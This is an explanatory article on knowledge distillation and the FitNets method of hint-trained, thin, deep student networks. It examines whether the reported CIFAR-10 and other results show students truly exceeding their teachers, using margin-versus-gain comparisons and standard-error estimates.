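# FitNets and the claim that a distilled student network can exceed its teacher

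## Teacher networks, student networks and soft targets

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, with help from another that is already trained, the teacher. The student is normally smaller and a little less accurate. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) reported an exception in *FitNets*. On a standard image-recognition test, a student with about a tenth of its teacher's parameters scored 91.06%, while the teacher scored 90.18%.

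The test was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Networks train on 50,000 of the photographs, and researchers hold back another 10,000 for testing. The student classified 88 more of the test photographs correctly than its teacher. This lead is small but unexpected, because the student had far fewer parameters and learned partly from the teacher. It is harder to establish whether the student won because of the teacher.

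### Layers, depth and width

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each class through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the network's parameters. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides over the image and applies the same weights at every position. The output of one filter is a channel. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units or channels in each.

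A network can be deeper than another and still have far fewer weights if its layers are thinner. A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters, 192 input channels and 192 output channels has 3 × 3 × 192 × 192 weights, or about 332,000. With 32 input and 32 output channels, it has about 9,200, so 36 of the thin layers have no more weights than one of the wide ones.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and its gradient shows which way to change each weight to reduce the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in that direction, then repeats the calculation on fresh examples, many thousands of times. Researchers judge the trained network by its test accuracy, the share of held-back examples it classifies correctly, because a network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones.

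### Logits, softmax and temperature

The raw scores that a classifier gives the classes are its logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one. If zₖ is the logit of class k, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature. Ordinary classification uses τ = 1. Suppose a teacher looks at a photograph of a cat and produces logits of 6, 3 and 1 for three classes:

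| Class | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Truck | 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Raising the temperature brings the class probabilities closer together without changing their order. The resulting probabilities are the soft targets. The training data instead gives a hard target, which for an image of a cat is 1 for cat and 0 for every other class.

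Soft targets contain information about how the wrong answers compare, which the label lacks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier will very rarely mistake it for a garbage truck, but is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. However, a confident teacher gives wrong answers such small probabilities that the differences between them barely affect the loss. For example, a handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7.

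The cat photograph shows how temperature helps with this. At the start of training, a student might give all three classes equal logits. The hard label then pushes its dog and truck scores down equally. The teacher's probabilities at τ = 1 push truck down only about 14% harder than dog, so they work almost like the label. At τ = 3, the push on truck is more than twice the push on dog, which gives the student a usable signal that cats resemble dogs more than trucks.

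High temperatures are common practice in image classification, but distillation doesn't require them. Most methods for distilling large language models now leave τ at 1, according to *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (2026).

### The output-distillation loss

Training a student to match the teacher's logits or soft targets is output distillation. The usual loss rests on cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ log bₖ, which is smallest when the predicted probabilities b equal the target probabilities a. Write y for the true label, s for the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and s′ and t′ for the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature τ. The student then minimises

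L = H(y, s) + λ H(t′, s′)

The first term is ordinary training on the labels. The second rewards agreement with the teacher, and λ sets its weight. Romero and colleagues used this form with τ = 3 and lowered λ from 4 to 1 during training. In *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) still present nearly the same loss as standard, replacing only the second cross-entropy with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. For a fixed teacher, the two measures differ by a constant, so they give the student the same gradient.

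The student therefore learns from the true labels as well as from the teacher. When the teacher gets a training image wrong, the label term still pushes the student towards the right answer. Hinton and colleagues found that including the labels helped significantly. They explained that a small student usually cannot match the soft targets exactly, so it is better for it to err towards the correct class. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) dropped the label term from the main experiments in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* so that the labels would not confound their measurements of how closely students copy teachers.

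Raising the temperature τ shrinks the gradient of the soft-target term roughly in proportion to 1/τ². Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by τ² to compensate, and then give the labels a considerably lower weight than the teacher. The FitNets loss, as written, has no τ² factor. At τ = 3, its initial λ of 4 is therefore equivalent to a weight of 4/9 on the soft-target term in Hinton's convention, and its final λ of 1 to a weight of 1/9. The labels had a larger part in training the FitNets students than the values of λ suggest.

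### From compressed ensembles to thin, deep students

Distillation began as a way to save computation. Averaging the predictions of many models, called an ensemble, generally beats any one of them but takes far more computation. In *Model Compression* (2006), Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used a large ensemble to label a large set of unlabelled data, then trained one small neural network on the result. The small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate. Stanton and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, describing the compressed network as one that "matched or outperformed its teacher", so the idea that a student can match its teacher predates FitNets.

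In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Ba and Caruana used compression to test whether deep networks beat shallow ones only because the training methods of the day could not find good shallow solutions. They trained deep networks, then trained shallow but very wide students to match the deep networks' logits, minimising the squared difference and using no true labels. They used logits because softmax discards information. For example, logits of (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10) yield identical probabilities, although the teacher has scored the two cases differently.

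On TIMIT, a speech-recognition benchmark, a student with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units had an error rate of 23.1% when it learned from the labels and 21.6% when it learned from an ensemble of nine deep networks. The second result was better than that of a three-layer network with about as many parameters (21.9%), but worse than that of the teacher ensemble (18.5%).

The CIFAR-10 results were less clear-cut. The shallow student's error fell from 21.8% to 15.1% when it copied a single deep teacher, which had an error of 12.0%. But the copying student also trained on a million extra images labelled by the teacher, and it needed a convolutional layer to reach 15.1%. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, put the student's size at about thirty times the teacher's. Caruana co-wrote this follow-up, which concludes that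 the nets do need to be both. With an ensemble of 16 networks as teacher (93.8% accurate) and a careful automated search over training settings, the best student with one convolutional layer reached 87.7%, against 92.6% for the best with four. Deeper students also gained less from the teacher. Among students with 10 million parameters, it added 2.7 points with one convolutional layer and 0.8 with four.

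In work first presented at a 2014 workshop, Hinton and colleagues introduced the temperature τ and the name "distillation". They also showed that Ba and Caruana's method is a limiting case of theirs. When τ is large compared with the logits, exp(z/τ) is close to 1 + z/τ. If the student's logits zₖ and the teacher's logits vₖ each average zero over the N classes, the gradient of the soft-target term for class k reduces to (zₖ − vₖ)/(Nτ²), which is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of a squared difference between logits. At lower temperatures, the loss depends less on matching the logits of classes to which the teacher gives very low probability, which can help a student too small to copy everything.

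The first experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 errors when trained on its own and 74 after distillation at a temperature of 20. A variant of the experiment shows how much information the soft targets carry. The experimenters removed every 3 from the student's training images, so its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities the teacher gave that other digits were 3s. The student's scores for 3 were consistently too low, but after the experimenters raised them by a constant, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

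In all of this work on convolutional networks, the student was about as deep as the teacher, or shallower and wider. Romero and colleagues instead made the student deeper and thinner, on the view that depth produces better representations and thinness limits computation. Such networks were hard to train in 2014, even with soft targets, so the team added a preliminary stage in which a middle layer of the student learns to predict the output of a hidden layer of the teacher, called the "hint".

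### Two comparisons behind "exceeds the teacher"

A claim that a student exceeds its teacher invites two comparisons, and it is easy to read one as the other. The margin over the teacher is the distilled student's accuracy minus the teacher's accuracy. The distillation gain is the distilled student's accuracy minus that of the same network trained on the true labels alone. A little algebra connects them:

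margin = gain + (accuracy of the student alone − accuracy of the teacher)

A student with a better design than its teacher's can outperform the teacher without any help from it. If the student is much weaker on its own, it may still trail the teacher even after a large gain. Ba and Caruana's CIFAR-10 student, for example, gained 6.7 points and still trailed its teacher by 3.1.

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained networks to recognise which sprays of particles at the Large Hadron Collider come from top quarks. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top-quark spray scores higher than a randomly chosen background one. The students had about a tenth of the parameters of the teachers shown here, ParT and a version of ParT first trained (pretrained) on a much larger dataset.

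| Teacher | Student | Teacher's AUC | Student alone | Student distilled | Margin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParT | L-GATr-slim | 0.98571 | 0.98622 | 0.98643 | +0.00072 | +0.00021 |
| ParT | Transformer | 0.98571 | 0.98512 | 0.98617 | +0.00046 | +0.00105 |
| ParT, pretrained | L-GATr-slim | 0.98769 | 0.98622 | 0.98732 | −0.00037 | +0.00110 |

L-GATr-slim was ahead of the plain ParT before distillation, so most of its margin did not come from the teacher. Its gain from distillation, 0.00021, is not much larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs of the undistilled student (0.00016). The Transformer's smaller margin is better evidence for distillation, since that network started below ParT and finished above it. L-GATr-slim gained most from the pretrained teacher, which it did not beat. Choosing a weaker teacher can therefore produce a larger margin.

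The gain is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how well the experimenters trained the student that had no teacher. Hinton and colleagues trained their large MNIST network with dropout (randomly switching units off), constraints on its weights and shifted copies of the images, all of which protect against overfitting. They used none of these for the small network that made 146 errors. The same precautions might have produced some of the improvement to 74 errors without a teacher.

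Claims that students outperform their teachers are still appearing. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters that averaged 76.11% over six sets of problems, against 73.82% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student's margin is 2.29 points, but measuring the gain from distillation would also require the 8-billion-parameter model's score after comparable training without the teacher. The headline figures from FitNets likewise give the student's margin over its teacher, 0.88 points. Measuring the gain there would require the accuracy of the same thin, eleven-layer network after training on the labels alone.

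## How FitNets trains a deeper and thinner student

In 2014, thin networks with many layers often failed to train on the labels alone. Romero and colleagues built a series of CIFAR-10 networks limited to about 30 million multiplications per image, making the layers thinner as they added more. Training on the labels alone worked for up to five layers, and output distillation worked for up to seven. To train deeper networks, they needed the preliminary stage with hints, and they called the students trained this way FitNets.

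### Why thin, deep networks were attractive and hard to train

Each layer of a network builds its features from those of the layer before, so a deep network can reuse simple features in many complex ones. Theorists had shown that for some families of functions, deep networks are exponentially more expressive than shallow ones. The practical evidence for depth came from ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, where the two top performers had 19 and 22 layers. Those networks were also wide and took a lot of computation to run. Halving the width of a network cuts the computation per layer to about a quarter, so the network can have about four times as many layers for the same total computation.

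The deeper student is hard to train because a long chain of nonlinear layers gives a loss with a complicated shape, on which gradient descent can stall. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that the main obstacle is saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the loss still falls in some directions. Plateaus of high error surround these points, and learning can slow so much there that the network seems to have reached a minimum. Romero and colleagues cited this argument to explain why random initialisation is unlikely to give a very deep network a good starting point. But Dauphin and colleagues' remedy was a better optimiser, so their work doesn't show that a deep network needs a teacher.

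*Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes several ways other researchers had found around the problem. Simonyan and Zisserman trained a shallower network and copied its weights into the lower layers of a deeper one. Szegedy and colleagues attached small extra classifiers to a few of the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues attached one to every hidden layer and added up the losses. These classifiers learn from the ordinary labels. Romero and colleagues tried using the labels as targets for the inner layers of a thin, deep network on CIFAR-10, but the network failed to learn.

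A closer forerunner of FitNets is an experiment in *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2013), published the year before by Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote FitNets. Each 64×64 black-and-white image contains three small shapes, rotated and scaled at random, and the network has to tell whether all three are the same shape. Gülçehre and Bengio tried standard learning algorithms, which did no better than guessing. They then divided a network into two parts. They trained the first part to identify the shape at each location, and the second part learned the task from the first part's output. The same architecture failed without these intermediate targets.

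In that experiment, training succeeded only with a good intermediate target. But Gülçehre and Bengio had to know in advance that the first part of the network should learn shape categories. Nobody can write down what the middle of a network should compute for photographs of cats and trucks, so Romero and colleagues took the targets from a network that had already learned the task.

### Choosing the hint and the guided layer

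The method starts with a trained teacher and a student with random weights. The experimenter picks one hidden layer in each. The teacher layer's output is the hint, and the student layer that learns to predict it is the guided layer. Romero and colleagues say they chose the middle layer of each network.

Their CIFAR-10 teacher has three convolutional layers, with 96, 192 and 192 channels. After these come a fully connected layer, in which every unit reads every output of the layer before, and a softmax layer. The hint is the output of the second convolutional layer. The paper lists these guided layers for its four main students:

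| Student | Layers | Convolutional layers | Guided layer | Channels in guided layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitNet 1 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| FitNet 2 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 80 |
| FitNet 3 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 80 |
| FitNet 4 | 19 | 17 | 11 | 80 |

The teacher's hint layer and the student's guided layer are each about two-thirds of the way through their network's convolutional layers. (For the two eleven-layer designs, another table in the same appendix gives layer 7 as the guided layer.) The rule was loose, since on a face-detection task the hint came from the last of the teacher's three convolutional layers and the guided layer was the fifth of the student's seven.

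Later experiments on language models suggest that the exact pairing of teacher and student layers may not matter much. In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) trained three-layer students from twelve-layer teachers and paired the layers in several ways, including in reverse order. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, students that started from random weights scored 72.5% with the layers in the natural order, 69.3% in reverse and 63.2% with no matching of hidden layers. The proposed explanation is that, seen from a student layer, the directions towards different teacher layers mostly form acute angles, so matching any of them moves the student in roughly the same direction.

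This finding may not carry over to FitNets, because these students were shallower than their teachers and learned to match outputs and hidden layers at the same time. Not all later studies agree with it, either. *DistillLens* (2026) reports gains whichever layers were matched, but the gains were larger when the layers were spread through the network than when they were consecutive. *CompoDistill* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, calls the pairing of layers critical and found that matching them in groups worked best.

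### The regressor

The student cannot copy the hint directly because the two layers differ in size. FitNet 4's guided layer has 80 channels and the hint has 192, and their feature maps can also differ in height and width. Romero and colleagues therefore add a temporary layer, the regressor, on top of the guided layer to produce an output with the same shape as the hint.

A fully connected regressor would be very large. For example, a guided layer that produces an 8×8 map with 80 channels outputs 8 × 8 × 80 = 5,120 numbers, and a 6×6 hint with 192 channels contains 6 × 6 × 192 = 6,912. Connecting every output to every number in the hint takes about 35.4 million weights. FitNet 4 has about 2.5 million parameters in total, so this temporary layer would be about fourteen times the size of the network it is used to train.

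Romero and colleagues used a convolutional regressor instead. A filter of size k×k that slides over a map of size N without padding produces a map of size N − k + 1. To get from 8 to 6, k must be 3. Each of the 192 output channels then needs a 3×3 filter over 80 input channels, and the total is

3 × 3 × 80 × 192 = 138,240 weights

This is 256 times fewer. The convolutional version also preserves the layout of the image, since each position in the predicted hint depends only on a small patch of the student's map. That patch covers roughly the same region of the image as the teacher's activation at that position.

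The regressor must also apply the same nonlinear function as the hint layer, so that the two outputs are comparable. In the CIFAR-10 networks, this function is maxout, which *Maxout Networks* (2013) introduced. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and outputs the largest. The convolutional layers in these networks use two sums per unit. A maxout regressor with two sums per unit would need twice the number of weights given above, but the ratio between the two designs would be the same.

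Because the regressor is trained along with the student, the guided layer does not have to reproduce the teacher's channels one by one. Its 80 channels can be organised differently, provided that the regressor can predict the teacher's 192 from them.

### Stage one: predicting the hint

The first stage minimises the hint loss:

L_HT(W_guided, W_r) = ½ ‖u_h(x; W_hint) − r(v_g(x; W_guided); W_r)‖²

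Here x is a training image. The function u_h is the part of the teacher up to the hint layer h, with fixed weights W_hint. The function v_g is the part of the student up to the guided layer g, with weights W_guided. The regressor r has weights W_r. The double bars with the exponent 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the predicted hint and the real one.

If the teacher's activation at one position is 2.0 and the regressor predicts 1.5, that position adds ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 to the loss. The gradient with respect to the prediction has magnitude 0.5, the size of the error, and gradient descent moves the prediction up. The gradient is backpropagated through the regressor into the student, so W_r and W_guided are updated together. The layers above the guided layer keep their random weights.

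The hint loss uses no labels. It also gives the student far more targets per image than output distillation does, with 6,912 numbers in the example above compared with ten class probabilities on CIFAR-10. The error signal passes through fewer layers too. In FitNet 4, it starts at layer 11 instead of layer 19.

A low hint loss does not prove that the student has learned anything. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, Balachandran and Prashant (2026) froze the student so that it could not learn. The hint loss still fell from 0.175 to 0.0073 because the regressor had drifted towards predicting zero everywhere, which is nearly right when most of a hint's values are small. They removed this shortcut by rescaling the features at each position to a standard length before comparing them, which the original hint loss does not do.

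### Stage two: training the whole student

After the first stage, FitNets discards the regressor. The student keeps its learned weights up to the guided layer, and the layers above still have their random initial weights. All the layers then train together on the output-distillation loss, which uses both the true labels and the teacher's soft targets. This stage doesn't use the hint loss, so the guided layer is no longer trained to match the teacher's features.

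For the CIFAR-10 students, Romero and colleagues drew every initial weight uniformly from between −0.005 and 0.005. This narrow range may itself have made the deep networks harder to train. They kept the temperature at 3 and lowered λ, the weight on the soft targets, linearly from 4 to 1 over 500 epochs (passes through the training images). They used RMSProp, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with an initial learning rate of 0.005 and 128 images per step.

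The FitNets paper set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images to decide when to stop training. Each stage ended after 100 epochs without improvement on those images, or after 500 epochs in total. For the final CIFAR-10 results, it then retrained the student on all 50,000 images for the number of epochs selected this way.

The second stage is ordinary output distillation, so Romero and colleagues say that the only difference between hint training and output distillation "is the starting point in the parameter space". If two otherwise identical students minimise the same loss, one starting from random weights and the other from hint-trained weights, any difference between them comes from the first stage.

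But the first stage trains the lower layers for up to 500 extra epochs, so a hint-trained student gets more computation than one trained without hints. Romero and colleagues' published code also has an optional setting that scales the learning rate of the pre-trained layers during the second stage. A run that used it would differ from plain output distillation in more than its initial weights.

Many later methods, including those of Yu and colleagues and of Balachandran and Prashant, train on the sum of the feature-matching loss and the output loss throughout, so the teacher's features constrain the student until the end. FitNets uses the hint only in the first stage, so the hint can help only if its effect on the weights lasts through a second stage that may be hundreds of epochs long.

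### Hints as a regulariser

Romero and colleagues describe hints as a form of regularisation, a restriction on what a network can learn that makes it less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training examples. Hints require the student's lower layers to be able to predict the teacher's features.

Training the student to match the teacher's features can constrain it too much. Romero and colleagues warn that the deeper the guided layer, the less flexibility the student has. If the guided layer were the last one before the classifier, the first stage would train almost the whole student to imitate a shallower network's features, leaving almost no layers to build on them. A guided layer near the middle leaves the upper layers free to do so. In FitNet 4, the first stage trains 11 of the 17 convolutional layers, but these are the thinner ones and hold just under a third of the convolutional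 weights.

A network's starting point can have lasting effects even though the second stage of training can undo it. According to Gülçehre and Bengio, Erhan and colleagues found that pre-training also acted as a regulariser, and that the examples a network sees early in training influence the final result much more than later ones.

Romero and colleagues conclude that hints are a stronger regulariser than soft targets, because the hint-trained students did better on the test images. This is weak evidence, since a student with better starting weights might fit the training data better, which could also raise its test accuracy. Comparing the gaps between training and test accuracy would give better evidence.

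Matching hidden layers does not always protect against overfitting, either. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues trained students to turn structured data into sentences. Among students that started from random weights, those that matched only the teacher's outputs scored 38.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, while those that also matched its hidden layers scored between 32.6 and 33.9. The researchers suspect that matching the hidden layers made these students overfit.

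### Hints as a curriculum

Romero and colleagues also present their method as a form of curriculum learning, in which a network trains on easy material before hard material. One theory of why this works is that the easy material gives a smoother loss, so gradient descent can find a good minimum and then follow it as the problem gradually changes into the real one.

The FitNets curriculum has two parts. The student first learns intermediate features from the hint, before it learns to classify. In the second stage, images count for more when the teacher is more confident about them. In the earlier example of a cat photograph, the teacher's probability for cat was 0.64 at τ = 3. For a harder photograph with logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, it is 0.39. An untrained student that gives each of the three classes a probability of one third is too low by 0.31 on the easy image and by 0.06 on the hard one,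 so the soft targets push its cat score up about five times as strongly on the easy image. As λ falls from 4 to 1, the soft targets lose influence relative to the labels, which treat easy and hard images alike.

This account works best early in training, because the push depends on the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, not only on the teacher's confidence. Once the student is confident, an uncertain teacher can push hard in the other direction. If the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.64 on the harder photograph, the soft target pulls it back towards 0.39, about four times as strongly as it pushed the untrained student up.

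Unlike earlier curricula, this one doesn't require anyone to design it. Researchers had previously ranked examples by hand-made measures of difficulty or, like Gülçehre and Bengio, supplied intermediate targets from their own knowledge of the task. A trained teacher provides both automatically. Weinshall (2018) later applied a similar idea, using another classifier to rank training examples by presumed difficulty.

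A finished teacher may not be the best source of a curriculum. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes students trained on a series of snapshots saved while the teacher was still learning. The main test case was sparse parity, where the network must work out whether the number of ones at a few unknown positions in a string of bits is odd or even. The snapshots helped the student learn faster, and the paper proves that they reduced the number of examples it needed. The final teacher alone did not provide this curriculum. FitNets takes all its targets from the final teacher, so any curriculum in it must come from the order of the two stages and from the teacher's varying confidence.

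## What the FitNets experiments showed

Romero and colleagues tested hint training on five image datasets. At least one student beat its teacher on four of them, and the student fell just short on the fifth. In the narrowest win, the student classified 4 more images in 10,000 correctly than its teacher, and in the widest, its error rate was less than half the teacher's. The hints' contribution is less clear, because only some of the experiments include the same student trained without them.

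### Four students on CIFAR-10

Besides accuracy, Romero and colleagues measured how fast the four CIFAR-10 students and their teacher ran on a graphics processor (GPU).

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Times smaller than teacher | Multiplications per image | Times faster than teacher | Accuracy | Margin over teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 | 9M | 1 | 725M | 1 | 90.18% | |
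| FitNet 1 | 11 | 250K | 36 | 30M | 13.36 | 89.01% | −1.17 |
| FitNet 2 | 11 | 862K | 10.44 | 108M | 4.64 | 91.06% | +0.88 |
| FitNet 3 | 13 | 1.6M | 5.62 | 392M | 1.37 | 91.10% | +0.92 |
| FitNet 4 | 19 | 2.5M | 3.60 | 382M | 1.52 | 91.61% | +1.43 |

The paper's abstract highlights a student with "almost 10.4 times less parameters" than the teacher it outperforms. That student is FitNet 2. The most accurate student, FitNet 4, is only 3.6 times smaller than the teacher and about one and a half times faster. FitNet 1 is 36 times smaller, but it lost to the teacher. (Romero and colleagues put its loss at 1.3% and FitNet 4's gain at 1.6%. These figures fit the table only as proportions of the teacher's accuracy.)

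Larger students were not always much more accurate. FitNet 3 has nearly twice the parameters of FitNet 2 and does more than three times the multiplications, yet it classified only four more test images correctly. FitNet 4 does slightly less computation than FitNet 3 but has six more layers, and it classified another 51 images correctly. This fits the view that depth matters, although FitNet 4 also has 900,000 more parameters.

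The students' speed-ups are smaller than their savings in multiplications. FitNet 1 did 24 times fewer multiplications than the teacher but ran only 13 times faster, probably because a GPU can do the work within a layer in parallel but has to compute the layers in order, so a deep, thin network loses some of its advantage.

Romero and colleagues also compare FitNet 4 with the best of Ba and Caruana's compressed networks, which reached 85.8% with 28 times as many parameters. But Ba and Caruana deliberately made their students shallow, so the comparison is mostly evidence about depth. Lee and colleagues' deeply supervised network, which was trained without a teacher but with extra classifiers on its hidden layers, scored 91.78%, slightly more than FitNet 4.

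### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has a tenth of the examples. Romero and colleagues reused the FitNet 4 architecture and its CIFAR-10 settings, including the number of epochs. The student scored 64.96% and the teacher 63.54%. This margin of 1.42 points is almost the same as the margin on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-100 teacher may have been easier to beat than it should have been. Its design and training recipe came from *Maxout Networks*, which mostly reused its CIFAR-10 settings because there was no time to tune them thoroughly for CIFAR-100. The FitNets teacher already did better than the 61.43% accuracy published in that paper, and more tuning might have improved it further, though the student's settings also came from CIFAR-10.

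SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, and the task is to name the digit in the centre. It has about 600,000 training images, most of them fairly easy, and 26,032 test images. The student had an error rate of 2.42% with 1.5 million parameters, and the teacher had 2.38% with 4.9 million. The difference is about ten test images, so the student roughly matched a teacher three times its size. The paper is inconsistent about the student's design, which has 13 layers in the main text, making it similar to FitNet 3, but is the 19-layer FitNet 4 in the appendix. The parameter count fits the 13-layer version better.

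Romero and colleagues do not report CIFAR-100 or SVHN results for a student trained on the labels alone or with output distillation alone. Their results on these datasets therefore show how the student compares with the teacher, but not how much distillation improved the student.

### What hints added to soft targets

On MNIST, Romero and colleagues trained the same student architecture in three ways, using the labels alone, output distillation, or hints followed by output distillation. The teacher had three convolutional layers, while the student had six much thinner ones and about 8% of the teacher's parameters.

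| Network | Parameters | Error | Mistakes in 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 361K | 0.55% | 55 |
| Student, labels alone | 30K | 1.9% | about 190 |
| Student, output distillation | 30K | 0.65% | 65 |
| Student, hints and then output distillation | 30K | 0.51% | 51 |

Most of the student's improvement came from output distillation, whose soft targets removed 125 mistakes and left it with ten more than the teacher. Adding hints removed another 14, so the student finished with four fewer mistakes than the teacher.

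The labels-only result also looks poor for this architecture, since *All you need is a good init* (2015) reports an error of only 0.48% for a student of the same size trained without hints. A weak baseline makes the gain from distillation look larger, as with the small MNIST network of Hinton and colleagues.

Romero and colleagues also compared output distillation with hint training on AFLW, a collection of about 25,000 annotated faces. They shrank the faces to 16×16 pixels, added 25,000 ImageNet patches without faces, and trained networks to tell faces from non-faces. These networks used rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, instead of maxout units. The teacher had three convolutional layers, and the two students each had seven, with one student much thinner than the other.

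| Network | Multiplications | Error with output distillation | Error with hints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller student | 15 times fewer than teacher | 4.58% | 2.55% |
| Larger student | 2.5 times fewer than teacher | 1.95% | 1.85% |

The teacher's error was 4.21%. Output distillation alone gave the larger student less than half that error, and adding hints lowered it by only another 0.1 percentage points, or about five of the roughly 5,000 patches held back from training. The smaller student did worse than the teacher without hints but much better than it with them. Romero and colleagues conclude that hints are most useful for thinner networks, and these results support that conclusion.

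But the experimenters trained neither student on the labels alone, so the larger student might have beaten this teacher without its help. All the AFLW errors are also somewhat optimistic, because the experimenters measured them on the same validation patches they used to pick the best point in each student's training.

### Depth under a fixed budget

To test the effect of depth alone, Romero and colleagues built CIFAR-10 networks of 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers at each of two computational budgets, about 30 million and 107 million multiplications per image. At the smaller budget, the five-layer network has three convolutional layers with 64 channels each, while the eleven-layer network has nine, starting at 16 channels and ending at 64. The eleven-layer networks have the same designs as FitNet 1 and FitNet 2.

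Hint training worked at every depth with a budget of 30 million multiplications, while training on labels alone worked only up to five layers and output distillation up to seven. (Romero and colleagues write that hint training reached 13 layers at this budget, although the deepest network they describe for the experiment has 11.) These results are their most direct evidence that hints make deep, thin networks trainable.

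Among networks trained with hints, those with eleven layers scored 3.4 points higher than those with five at the smaller computational budget and 4.11 points higher at the larger one. Hints helped much less in a network that could also learn without them. The seven-layer network with 107 million multiplications scored 89.45% without hints and about 90.1% with them.

Without hints, the seven-layer student comes close to the teacher's 90.18%. The comparison favours the teacher because the networks in the depth experiment trained on only 40,000 images, without the final retraining on all 50,000. In *Maxout Networks*, adding back the 10,000 validation images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 1.5 points, in a version trained without altered copies of the images. Half that improvement would take the seven-layer student just past the teacher, even without hints. Romero and colleagues do not report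 retraining this student on all 50,000 images.

The depth comparison is better controlled than the comparison between students and teacher, since every network in it uses 3×3 filters and similar training. But adding layers also enlarged the area of the image that each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on. That area is 18×18 pixels in the five-layer design and would be 46×46 in the eleven-layer design, larger than the whole 32×32 image. The shallow network may have done worse partly because it never combined information from distant parts of the image before its final pooling step. Larger filters would also have enlarged the area, but they would have required more computation per channel.

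### Class labels in place of hints

Even if the middle of a deep network needs its own target, a teacher might not have to supply it, since the true labels are already available. Romero and colleagues tested this possibility with the 19-layer architecture of FitNet 4.

The experimenters tried four arrangements in which a middle layer learned to predict the class. In two, this layer trained first and the whole network afterwards, as in FitNets. In the other two, the middle and final layers trained together. In each pair, one network's final layer learned from the labels alone, while the other's also used the teacher's soft targets. All four networks failed to learn. They also varied the initial weights and learning rate for the jointly trained network that used only labels, but it still failed.

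The network did learn when it was trained with Lee and colleagues' extra classifiers on every hidden layer, but it reached only 88.2% accuracy, compared with 91.61% when it was trained with the teacher's hints and soft targets.

Romero and colleagues suggest that class labels are too demanding a target for a middle layer. A middle layer trained to separate cats from dogs may discard details that later layers could use. The teacher's hint also comes from a middle layer, so its features are only partly processed.

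This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it. Unlike FitNet 4, the 88.2% network had no soft targets at the output. Its extra classifiers also acted on every hidden layer, whereas a hint trains a single guided layer and is then dropped. Any of these differences could account for part of the 3.41-point gap.

The 88.2% result is also the closest thing in the paper to a score for FitNet 4 without a teacher. If 88.2% is taken as the student's accuracy alone, the student started 1.98 points behind the teacher, gained 3.41, and finished 1.43 ahead. On these figures, it would not have beaten the teacher without the teacher's help. But the same result shows that gradient descent could train a 19-layer network of this shape on labels alone, given enough extra classifiers, so the failures of the other four networks were not due to a hard limit of the architecture.

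### Chance and the size of the margins

Romero and colleagues give one figure for each network, without error bars or a number of repetitions, so the results apparently come from single runs. Chance could affect them through both the test images and the training. A different 10,000 photographs would have given slightly different scores, and training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order.

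The paper contains no estimate of the first kind, but its figures are enough for a rough one. If two networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n test images, the standard error of the difference, meaning its typical chance variation, is approximately

√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

For FitNet 4 and its teacher, this is about 0.41 points, so the margin of 1.43 is about 3.5 standard errors. A difference of two or more is the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. The same calculation for the other experiments gives:

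| Experiment | Margin over teacher (points) | Standard error (points) | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FitNet 2 | +0.88 | 0.41 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FitNet 4 | +1.43 | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.42 | 0.68 | 2.1 |
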